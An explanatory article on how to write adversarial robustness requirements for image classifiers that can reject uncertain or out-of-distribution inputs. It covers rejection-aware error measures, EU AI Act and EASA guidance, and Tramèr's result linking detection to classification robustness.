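# Adversarial robustness requirements for inputs that a classifier flags as uncertain or out-of-distribution

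## Classifiers that may decline to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which output one number per class for each input. The numbers add up to one, and people read them as probabilities. The class with the largest number becomes the label, and that number is the classifier's confidence. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the labels stay correct when someone deliberately alters the inputs to cause errors.

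Some classifiers can decline to answer when an input looks doubtful or unlike anything in the training data. The system flags the input, withholds the label and passes the input to a fallback, which might be a person, a stronger model or a safe stop. A requirement for such a system has to specify how much robustness to demand on flagged inputs. The system computes the flag from the same input that the attacker has altered, so the attacker may be able to change the flag too. This complicates the argument for demanding less robustness on flagged inputs, which is that a label nobody receives can hardly do harm.

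### Small changes, large errors

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as ordinary inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that lead a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. Their one-step method computes how the model's loss (the number that training minimizes) changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

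The attack works because many small pixel changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, it changes each pixel by at most ε but moves the output by ε·m·n. That total grows with the number of pixels, and an image typically has thousands. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, though people could still read them easily. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

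The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the attacker is assumed to make, and a robustness figure is meaningful only for a stated budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argue that calling a model robust first requires specifying the set S of changes it should resist. For images, S usually contains every change that moves no colour value by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of a digital image.

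The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimum wrapped around a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y its true label, θ the model's parameters and L the loss. The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts θ to lower the loss on the changed input. In practice, the search takes small steps that increase the loss, moving δ back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

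Adversarial training makes classifiers much more robust, but still not robust enough. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack at the standard perturbation budget. The top entry, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack. More than a quarter of the test images are therefore still mislabeled, even though the benchmark has only ten classes and the defender knew the budget in advance. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than networks that only label clean images. Because robustness takes this extra data and capacity, developers have a reason to look for inputs on which they could drop the requirement.

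### What "uncertain" can mean

The obvious inputs to reject are those the classifier is unsure about. The classifier uses an uncertainty score to decide whether to reject an input. The score might be based on low confidence, entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes), or distance from the training data. These scores can disagree, partly because there is more than one way to be uncertain.

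The usual division is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) describes *aleatoric* uncertainty as coming from randomness in the data, such as noisy labels or overlapping classes. A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits the network was trained on. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge and should shrink as training data accumulate. For example, a network trained on only three examples of a rare disease has epistemic uncertainty about that disease.

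The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can shift. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely cited survey, points out that an extra measurement can separate two classes that used to overlap but also makes the model harder to fit, so aleatoric uncertainty turns into epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) finds that one school counts errors from choosing too simple a type of model as aleatoric uncertainty, while another does not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the two-way scheme contains contradictions and needs replacing.

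A more recent objection bears directly on unfamiliar inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, into a kind that more samples from the current source can reduce and a kind that only data from a different source can reduce. If that is right, a developer can't assume that an uncertainty score reflects everything the model doesn't know just because the score falls steadily as the dataset grows.

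Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source than the training data. A digit classifier that receives a photograph of a dog still outputs ten numbers that add up to one, and one of them can be large. Adversarial examples are unlikely to occur naturally, which suggests that an OOD detector should flag them. However, each lies within ε of an ordinary image, so in pixel distance they are about as close to familiar data as an input can be. Each detector therefore has to be tested to find out whether it flags them.

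Requiring a robustly correct label can seem unreasonable when an input is flagged as uncertain or out-of-distribution. An ambiguous scrawl may have no single correct label, and a picture of a dog can't be labeled correctly by a classifier that has no class for dogs.

### The price of declining

The theory of when to decline is older than modern neural networks. C. K. Chow worked it out in papers of 1957 and 1970, and Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it compactly. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and rejecting costs a fixed amount c. Let p be the probability of the most likely class for the input at hand. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p, rejecting costs c, and the cheaper choice follows:

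reject when p ≤ 1 − c; otherwise answer with the most likely class.

Take c = 0.2, so that five rejections count as much as one error. The threshold is then 0.8. At p = 0.75, the expected loss is 0.25 from answering and 0.2 from rejecting, so the system should reject. At p = 0.9, the expected loss from answering is only 0.1, so it should answer. With two classes, the system should reject whenever the probability of the first class lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Charoenphakdee et al. observe that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is past the threshold, so the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

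The penalty c for rejecting an input must be strictly between 0 and one half for the two-class problem to be interesting. At c = 0, the system can reject everything without penalty. At one half or more, guessing is never worse on average than rejecting, so there is no reason to reject.

Chow's rule is optimal if p is the true probability, but a real system has only the network's estimate of p. How far one can trust that estimate depends on calibration, which is how closely, on average, reported confidence matches the share of correct answers.

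A selective classifier is a classifier with a rule for rejecting inputs. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Neither figure is much use alone, because a system can usually lower its risk by answering fewer inputs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) therefore judges such systems by the whole curve of accuracy against coverage as the rejection threshold changes. The shape of that curve depends on how the score used for rejection ranks inputs. As the threshold tightens, the score has to cause inputs that the classifier would get wrong to be rejected before those it would get right.

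The same reasoning now applies to some language models. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) describes a small network, attached to a language model, that estimates the chance that the final answer will be correct while the model is still writing out its reasoning. Generation stops when the estimate drops below the value assigned to the fallback. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, that value corresponds to Chow's 1 − c. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, a Qwen2.5 model solved 43% unaided. With a threshold that made it abstain on 90% of the problems, 91% of its remaining answers were right. Out of 100 problems, that is about nine right answers and one wrong one, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the unaided model. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to the 90 problems left unanswered.

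### The case for asking less

Those results concern inputs that nobody had tampered with. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, extended the reject option to adversarial inputs. Their reasoning starts from what happens after the classifier declines. A self-driving car that can't identify an object can steer around it, come to a controlled stop or prompt a human to take over. A diagnostic model can alert the doctor that further tests are necessary. Each of these outcomes is much better than a wrong answer, and the system only has to detect that it is too uncertain to answer.

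A classifier that must label every altered input correctly needs a decision boundary, the surface where one label gives way to another, that runs between the neighbourhoods of all the training examples. This surface gets complicated where two classes are close together. If the classifier may abstain in the gap, a simpler surface is enough, and Laidlaw and Feizi expected that a smaller model would be enough too. That would help because full robustness requires a lot of capacity and data.

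A classifier that abstains on every input never gives a wrong answer under attack, but it is useless. To rule this out, the definition counts abstaining on an unaltered input as an error, while abstaining on an altered one carries no penalty.

### The attacker picks the input

The argument assumes that attacked inputs receive high uncertainty scores. But the attacker chooses the input, and both the label and the uncertainty score depend on it, so an attacker who can change the label may also be able to change the score.

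Early results already suggested that a confidence threshold would miss many adversarial errors. Suppose the digit network with 97.6% average confidence in its errors had used Chow's rule with c = 0.2. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, at most 12% of the errors could have been at or below the threshold of 0.8, so the rule would have accepted at least 88% of them. The attack was designed only to increase the loss, not to produce confident errors. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on such examples, which reduced its error rate under attack to 17.9%. Its average confidence in the remaining errors was 81.4%. That average doesn't determine how many errors would pass the threshold, but it shows that the network was still fairly confident, on average, when it was wrong.

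*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six established adversarial training methods as selective classifiers and found that better robustness doesn't reliably fix this by itself. Some methods that raised accuracy under attack were slightly worse than plain adversarial training at ranking their own errors. With risk held to 5%, classifiers trained with three strong methods could answer 26%, 23% and 18% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

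Those numbers are worse than they may seem, because the three networks still labelled between about 50% and 55% of the attacked images correctly. With a score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one, each network could have answered more than half the images at the same risk. Most of the right answers were rejected because the score did not separate them from the wrong ones. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard battery that tries to change the label and ignores the rejection rule. An attacker who also targeted the score would be expected to do more damage.

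How much of a system an attacker can target depends on what he knows about it, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks accordingly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and may only be able to send it queries. In a white-box attack, he has full knowledge of the system. NIST counts adaptive attacks, in which he also knows about the defences, as white-box. It acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, but justifies it as a way to test against the worst case. A rejection rule is a defence, so an adaptive attacker knows its score and threshold.

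An attacker can make a wrong answer look certain, but he can also make an easy input look doubtful and so force a rejection. The system then gives no answer, right or wrong. NIST has a separate category, availability breakdown, for attacks that deny other users timely and reliable access to a system, and many forced rejections could have that effect.

### Three meanings of "relaxed"

People who propose a weaker requirement for flagged inputs may mean any of three concessions, each of which can be made without the others.

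(a) *The label may be wrong on rejected inputs.* This is close to what rejecting means, and every source that allows a reject option permits it. It assumes that the rest of the system doesn't use the withheld label. If a reviewer sees the classifier's best guess as a suggestion, a wrong guess can still influence the decision. The evidence should show what reaches the fallback and how well the fallback handles rejected inputs.

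(b) *Rejections that the attacker causes carry no penalty.* Laidlaw and Feizi make this assumption. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020), a method that trains the classifier and the rejection rule together against attack, gives every rejection a penalty of c, whether or not an attacker caused it. Suppose an attacker can force a rejection on every one of 1,000 inputs but can't get a single wrong answer accepted. By Laidlaw and Feizi's measure, the system has an adversarial error of zero. By the measure in *ATRO*, with c = 0.2, it does as badly as a system that answers all 1,000 and gets 200 wrong. Both measures are valid, but they suit different deployments, and choosing between them requires knowing how much harm a rejection does in the deployment at hand. For example, a car that stops on a motorway creates far more danger than one that stops in an empty car park.

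(c) *The rejection decision itself need not withstand attack.* This requirement assumes that the attacker targets the label and leaves the score alone. Kato and colleagues note in a remark that such an attack is weaker than the one in their main setting, where the attacker targets both, but they call the formulation practical. It might be practical if the score came from a separate sensor that the attacker could not reach. If the score comes from the same network and the same altered pixels as the label, the assumption needs separate support. That support has to come from an attack that targeted the score and failed, or from a proof that no change within the budget can switch the flag off. Neither the fallback's performance nor accuracy under attacks that ignored the score supports the assumption.

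## Writing the requirement: which outcomes count as errors

A classifier that can reject inputs has a third outcome besides a right or wrong answer, and a written requirement has to specify when a rejection counts as an error. Rejecting an unaltered photograph of a cat is an error, but if an attacker has changed every pixel, rejecting it might be a success or might be what the attacker wanted. Laws and official guidance leave this question open, so whoever writes the requirement has to choose a measure.

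### What existing rules require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers may use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting its vulnerabilities. It calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as adversarial examples.

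Machine learning researchers make a similar distinction. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns shifts in the data, from adversarial robustness. An input can look unfamiliar because of a data shift or an attack. A photograph taken in thick fog would come under paragraph 4, and one that someone had tampered with would come under paragraph 5.

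Neither paragraph exempts inputs that the system finds uncertain or unfamiliar. A reject option could help a provider comply with both, since it can help detect attacks and form part of a fail-safe plan. But an attacker who makes a system reject everything has altered its outputs and performance, so a measure that ignores forced rejections is hard to reconcile with paragraph 5. A provider could still argue about how much protection is "appropriate", because the article sets no perturbation budget, error rate or test. It only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

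As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the regulation's preamble, part of the delay is due to late technical standards, where a provider would normally look for a concrete measure.

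Aviation guidance covers operating limits in more detail. Developers define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which an AI component is meant to work. For a camera that guides landings, these might be ranges of altitude, weather and daylight. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that regulators ask where the domain's boundaries are, what the system should not be used for, and whether the tests cover abnormal and edge-case conditions. It also suggests asking how the operator will detect data drift, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour in service.

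The phrase "within its declared operational domain" limits where a developer has to prove good performance, but it does not excuse everything that happens outside that domain. To answer the questions about edge cases and monitoring, the developer also has to explain what happens near the boundary and how anyone would notice that the system had crossed it. EASA adds that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations".

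Many adversarial examples are inside the domain. A photograph of a runway taken in clear daylight from a permitted altitude meets every condition on the list, and it still does after an attacker shifts each pixel by a few grey levels.

EASA does accept less assurance in some cases, but for other reasons. An AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency's proposed rules would also allow controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. These concessions depend on who checks the output and how much harm it could do. An uncertainty flag is not an independent check, because the system acts on any output that is not flagged.

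Most of this aviation material is still provisional. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning offers "usable objectives" but not definitive guidance, and EASA released a proposed third issue for consultation in June 2026. In a November 2025 notice, EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the section of the AI Act that contains Article 15. The Act requires new aviation rules on AI safety components to take that section into account, so Article 15 will affect aircraft indirectly.

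EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), according to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) calls defining the ODD a key remaining challenge. Until a developer has defined the ODD, nobody can say for certain which inputs lie outside it.

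### Rejection as an error, and rejection for free

The strictest measure is robust error. Let f(x) be the system's output for input x, which is either a label or "reject", and let y be the true label. Then:

robust error = the share of inputs x for which some x′ within ε of x has f(x′) ≠ y.

If the requirement counts any output other than the true label as an error, it counts every rejection as one, because "reject" is never the true label. This holds whether or not anyone has altered the input. A car that stops safely because its classifier rejects a sign scores the same as one that misclassifies the sign and drives on.

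Robust error with detection is more lenient:

robust error with detection = the share of inputs x for which f(x) ≠ y, or some x′ within ε of x has an f(x′) that is neither y nor "reject".

Rejection counts as an error only on unaltered inputs, so a system that rejects everything still has an error of 100%.

Laidlaw and Feizi instead minimize natural error + λ × adversarial error. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the system mislabels or rejects, and adversarial error is the share for which some change gets a wrong label accepted. A larger λ gives more weight to attacks, but it can also favor a system that rejects everything. A classifier with a natural error of 10% and an adversarial error of 40% scores 0.1 + 0.4λ, while a system that rejects everything scores 1, which is lower whenever λ is above 2.25. A requirement that uses a weighted sum should therefore also limit natural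 error separately.

Another weakness of robust error with detection is that rejecting a perturbed input never counts as an error, even when the change is tiny. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that this is unrealistic for many applications. For example, a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign may be unable to determine how to react, and a human may have to step in and adjust the speed.

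### Letting the cost depend on the size of the change

Chen and colleagues propose a rejection loss ℓ(r), a penalty between 0 and 1 for rejecting an input after a change of size r. The loss may fall as r grows but never rises. They reason that a classifier ought to label a slightly altered image correctly, so rejecting it is an avoidable failure, while a heavily altered image may be too hard to label, in which case rejection may be the best outcome.

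They use two forms of the loss. The step loss has a cut-off α₀ between 0 and 1:

ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise.

Rejections after changes up to the cut-off are as bad as wrong labels, and rejections after larger changes are free. The ramp loss declines gradually:

ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t.

With t = 1, the loss falls linearly from 1 at no change to 0 at the full budget. A higher t makes it fall faster at first. At half the budget, it is 0.5 for t = 1, 0.25 for t = 2 and about 0.06 for t = 4.

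The total robust loss is the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss the attacker can cause. If any change within the budget gets a wrong label accepted, the input contributes 1. Otherwise it contributes the rejection loss for the smallest change that causes a rejection, or 0 if no change does.

Different users will want different rejection losses, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows the share of inputs that count as errors at each α from 0 to 1. A wrong label counts as an error after any change up to ε, and a rejection counts as an error after any change up to αε. At α = 0, the only rejections that count are those of unaltered inputs, which gives robust error with detection. At α = 1, every rejection within the budget counts, which gives ordinary robust error. The curve is flat for a classifier that never rejects.

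Take a budget of ε = 8 and five images, all of which the system labels correctly when they are unaltered.

| Image | Smallest change that causes rejection | Smallest change that causes a wrong label | Error at α = 0 | Error at α = 0.5 | Error at α = 1 | Linear ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | no | no | no | 0 |
| B | 6 | none | no | no | yes | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | none | no | yes | yes | 0.875 |
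| D | 3 | 7 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| E | none | 5 | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| All five | | | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.625 |

At α = 0, only D and E are errors, since the attacker can get a wrong label accepted for each. At α = 0.5, rejections after changes of up to 4 also count, which adds C. The attacker can also get D rejected with a change of 3, but D was already an error. At α = 1, B is an error too.

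For the linear ramp, B contributes 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 and C contributes 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. D and E contribute 1 each, and the average over the five images is 3.125/5 = 0.625.

The area under the curve is the same. The curve starts at 0.4, rises to 0.6 when α reaches 1/8 and C becomes an error, and rises to 0.8 when α reaches 6/8 and B becomes an error. The area is therefore 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.6 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.625. The two values match because an input's ramp loss equals the length of the range of α over which it counts as an error. For example, C counts as an error from 1/8 to 1, and its ramp loss is 0.875.

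Other losses can be calculated from the same curve without attacking the system again. The step loss is the height of the curve at α₀. Steeper ramps give more weight to the left end of the curve, so the five images score about 0.57 with t = 2 and 0.52 with t = 4. Chen and colleagues proved a general formula for any rejection loss that never increases with the size of the change.

That formula also covers the fixed loss c that Kato and colleagues assign to every rejection. If the system rejects none of the unaltered images, the average loss is the error at α = 0 plus c times the difference between the errors at α = 1 and α = 0. With c = 0.2, the average loss for the five images is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. If the system does reject some unaltered images, the calculation also needs the share of images that it rejects unaltered but never mislabels within the budget. The error at α = 0 counts each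 of these images as 1, but its loss should be c.

### A good score that hid a fault

Chen and colleagues tested these measures on a defence called CCAT, which trains a network to be less confident on altered images. On the MNIST digits, they gave the attacker a budget of 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which was larger than the budget used in training. CCAT rejected only 1.82% of the unaltered digits, and its robust accuracy with detection (100% minus robust error with detection) was 75.50%. By this measure alone, CCAT was easily the best of the five existing defences they tested, as the other four scored 0%.

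But for 99.30% of the test digits, CCAT rejected some altered version that differed by 0.02 or less, which is about five grey levels out of 255 and a twentieth of the attacker's budget. When rejections after changes this small count as errors, CCAT's error rises from 24.5% to 99.4%, so the 75.50% depends almost entirely on not counting rejections that an attacker can easily force. An attacker who only wanted to stop the system from giving answers could do so on nearly every digit, and robust error with detection would not reflect this. It takes an attack to find these changes, so the result doesn't mean that random noise of the same size would also cause rejections.

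Not all defences with a reject option have this fault. On CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, an adversarially trained network that rejected low-confidence inputs had an error of 50.0% with free rejection, and 50.1% when rejections after changes of up to a tenth of the budget also counted as errors. With the same change in counting, CCAT's error rose from 72.3% to 100%. Free rejection would have been harmless for the adversarially trained network, but nobody could have known that without measuring at least one more point on the curve.

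Looking only at the two ends of the curve can also hide a large difference between systems. Chen and colleagues' own method rejects an input if a small further change would alter its label. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, one version of the method had an error of 4.2% at α = 0 and at least 99.6% at α = 1. CCAT looks similar at the same budget, with 16.8% and 100%. But at α = 0.1, the error of Chen and colleagues' method was still 4.2%, while CCAT's had already reached 100%. Both systems can be made to reject nearly every digit, but this takes a much larger change with Chen and colleagues' method.

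The choice of rejection loss can reverse a ranking, so a supplier who could choose the loss after seeing the results could choose which method ranks first. In the same MNIST tests at budget 0.3, adversarial training with Chen and colleagues' rejection rule had a step loss of 0.039 at α₀ = 0.05. A network that combined TRADES, another form of adversarial training, with a simple confidence threshold had 0.061. With the ramp loss at t = 2, the results were 0.133 and 0.075, so the simple threshold did better. Chen and colleagues explain that digits with small changes are easy to label correctly, and that their method tends to reject inputs after large changes, which this ramp penalizes.

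### Which measure suits which application

Whether rejecting an altered input should count as an error depends partly on who the rejection harms. If a man alters his appearance to pass as someone else at a face-recognition gate, rejecting him keeps him out, as intended. Robust error with detection suits this case because it allows the gate to reject altered inputs but still counts turning away an unaltered employee as an error. It is unsuitable if the attacker can interfere with other people's images, for instance by shining a light into the camera to lock everyone out.

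When an attacker puts a sticker on a road sign, by contrast, someone else needs the classifier's answer. A rejection can partly achieve the attacker's goal, so the requirement has to penalize it. If the system has no usable fallback, a rejection should carry the same penalty as a wrong label, and ordinary robust error is the right measure.

A flat penalty for rejection fits systems in which each rejection uses about the same resources. If a radiologist has to read every rejected scan, the reading takes the same time whether the attacker changed the scan by one grey level or by eight, and the hospital usually won't know which. A loss that declines with the size of the change would be a poor estimate of that reading time. It measures how avoidable the rejection was, which is reasonable to ask of a supplier but is not the same as the harm the rejection causes.

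The step loss is useful when normal handling alters inputs by a known amount. Suppose compression and sensor noise change colour values by up to 2/255 and the attacker's budget is 8/255. Setting α₀ = 0.25 makes it an error to reject any input whose colour values have changed by 2/255 or less.

At a budget of 8/255, the α₀ cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 correspond to changes of 0.4/255 and 0.8/255. An 8-bit image file can't record a change smaller than 1/255. For stored images at this budget, a cut-off below 0.125 therefore adds nothing to robust error with detection.

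The ramp loss is useful for comparing defences when the tolerance is unknown, but it is a poor acceptance limit by itself because two systems can have the same loss even though few users would consider them equally safe. For example, a linear ramp loss of 0.3 could mean that an attacker can get a wrong label accepted for 30% of images, or that the attacker can get no wrong labels accepted but can cause 60% of images to be rejected using half the budget.

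Both the step and the ramp loss penalise rejecting an unaltered input as much as mislabelling it. This is too harsh for a screening programme, where a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary second look. The general formula allows a rejection loss below 1 for unaltered inputs, so the requirement can penalise rejecting them less than mislabelling them. It can also set different losses for different classes, since rejecting a stop sign may be more dangerous than rejecting a parking sign. Chen and colleagues leave losses that depend on the input itself to future work.

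These measures all require a true label y, so they don't cover out-of-distribution inputs that belong to none of the classes. For those inputs, the natural substitute is to count any accepted label as an error, including labels that the system accepts only after an attacker has altered the input. These errors need a separate test set and a separate limit.

### What the written requirement must name

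For a system that labels small colour photographs, a draft might read:

> The test inputs are photographs from the declared domain. The attacker may change any colour value by up to 8/255 and knows the network, the uncertainty score and the threshold. A photograph counts as an error if any such change makes the system accept a wrong label, or if the system rejects the photograph unaltered or after some change of up to 1/255. No more than 10% of photographs may be errors, and the system may reject no more than 5% of unaltered photographs. A photograph from the listed outside sources counts as an error if the system accepts any label for it, either unaltered or after some change of up to 8/255. No more than 5% of these outside photographs may be errors.

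Leaving out any of these items would make the requirement easier to pass. If the draft didn't specify the budget or distance measure, a supplier could choose a lenient one. If it didn't say that the attacker knows the score and threshold, a supplier could test with an attack that targets only the label. If it didn't limit rejections of unaltered photographs, a supplier could reject more of them to gain robustness, making the classifier less useful while staying within the overall 10%. Chen and colleagues kept their comparisons fair by setting each threshold to reject about 5% of the correctly labelled, unaltered images in a separate validation set for CIFAR-10, and about 1% for MNIST. A requirement should likewise make the supplier fix the threshold before the final test.

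An attack that fails to find an error doesn't prove that none exists, so error rates measured by attack are minimums. A certified guarantee gives a maximum, usually for a smaller perturbation budget or with some loss of accuracy. The draft requirement should specify which kind of evidence is acceptable and, if attacks are, how strong they have to be. It should also name the fallback, what information it receives and how many rejections it can handle in a day. It should state what the operator has to monitor after deployment and what level of rejections should prompt an investigation.

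Published systems have error rates far above the draft's 10% limit. Of the seven defences with a reject option that Chen and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the best had an error of 42.9% at a cut-off of 0.8/255, and a stricter cut-off of 1/255 could only raise that figure. The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard, a much more heavily trained network that never rejects anything, would also fail, with an error of about 26% at the same budget.

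## Estimating how much robustness the reject option saves

The draft requirement lets a system reject a photograph once its colour values have changed by more than 1/255. That is easier than giving the right label after every change up to 8/255. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that when a system can reject altered inputs without penalty, resisting changes of size ε is as hard as resisting changes of size ε/2 without a reject option, if computing time is ignored.

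Tramèr introduces the result with two imaginary defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A always answers, and it labels 90% of images correctly under attack at 4/255. Defence B may reject, and it reaches 90% at 8/255. Most researchers would doubt the claim for A, because the best classifier at the time trained without outside images reached only about 79% at 4/255. The claim for B is harder to judge, because detection has few long-standing results to compare it with. Tramèr's theorems show that the two claims are equivalent, apart from computing time.

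### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr calls a classifier with a reject option a detector. Suppose that a detector has a robust error with detection of β at distance ε. He uses it to build a classifier that always answers and has a robust error of at most β at distance ε/2. Given an input z, which an attacker may have altered, the new classifier follows three steps:

1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, output that label.
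2. If the detector rejects z, search all the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on an unaltered input x with true label y. This means it labels x correctly and accepts no wrong label within ε of x. The attacker moves x to z, a distance of at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, it must label z as y. If it rejects z, the search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x is one and lies within ε/2 of z.

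The search might find a different accepted input, w. Since w is within ε/2 of z and z is within ε/2 of x, w is at most ε from x, so its label must also be y. The new classifier is therefore right wherever the detector was robust. On unaltered inputs it is at least as accurate as the detector, because it copies every label the detector gives.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The converse starts with a classifier that always answers and has a robust error of β at distance ε/2. A detector built from it labels the input z, then searches within ε/2 of z for any input that gets a different label. The detector rejects z if there is one and outputs the label otherwise.

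If the classifier is robust at ε/2 on an input x, it gives every input within ε/2 of x the right label y, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. If an attacker could move x to some z within ε and get a wrong label accepted, the classifier would give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of z. But the point halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels it y, so the attack can't succeed. The detector's robust error with detection at ε is therefore at most β.

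Unlike the first direction, this one lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The detector rejects every unaltered input within ε/2 of a decision boundary, so its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls to the classifier's accuracy under attack. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports that its top CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. If the figure under attack is exact, the construction would give a detector with that same 73.71% accuracy at 16/255, twice the budget. But the detector would reject at least 20% of unaltered images, and the draft requirement allows 5%.

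### Why the factor is two

The same factor appears in error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can detect or correct errors. The simplest code sends each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. This code can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. If one or two bits flip, the receiver gets a mixture such as 010 or 110 and detects the error. To correct it, the receiver picks whichever of 000 and 111 is nearer, which gives the original message only if a single bit flipped.

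Much the same is true of images. Suppose two images with different labels are a distance d apart. A classifier that always answers has to switch labels somewhere between them, so it can't be robust to changes larger than d/2 on both images. A detector can accept only inputs very close to each image and reject everything in between. An attacker then has to move one image nearly all the way to the other to get a wrong label accepted. Tramèr's first construction, which searches for a nearby accepted input, corresponds to decoding a damaged message as the nearest codeword.

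### Slow to run, but no extra data

Neither construction is practical, because both require an exhaustive search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Within 4/255 of the image, each value can take up to nine settings, so the number of images to check can have more than 2,900 digits. Gradient methods search much faster but can miss a relevant input, which would make the first construction guess at random and the second accept an input that the detector should have rejected.

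A safer shortcut for the second construction is to use a certified classifier, which can prove that no nearby input gets a different label. The detector accepts an input only if the proof succeeds. Proofs sometimes fail for robust inputs, so this detector rejects more inputs than the exact search would.

The constructions are slow, but they use the original detector or classifier unchanged, so they need no new training data. This matters because data seems to limit robustness more than computing power does. Tramèr cites a proof that, for one artificial task, greater robustness requires more data however much computing power is available. He also notes that adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, so the remaining errors come from failing to generalize to new images. If nobody knows how to use slow computation to make classifiers more robust, a detector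 that implies an extraordinarily robust slow classifier deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built an equally robust fast one.

The first theorem also implies that if no classifier can reach a certain robust error at distance ε, however long it runs, then no detector can reach it at 2ε. (In one example Tramèr gives the second distance as ε/2, but his theorem supports only 2ε.) Classifier limits that depend on computing time don't carry over to detectors, because the constructed classifier may be too slow for them to apply.

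### Checking published claims

Tramèr used the first theorem to audit 14 published detectors. For each, he compared the claimed accuracy at distance ε with that of the best classifier he knew of at ε/2. Where a paper gave only detection rates, he got an upper limit on the robust error with detection by adding the share of unaltered inputs rejected, the share of attacked inputs missed, and the error rate on unaltered inputs. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these were 20%, 19% and 5%, which add up to 44%, so the claimed accuracy was at least 56%.

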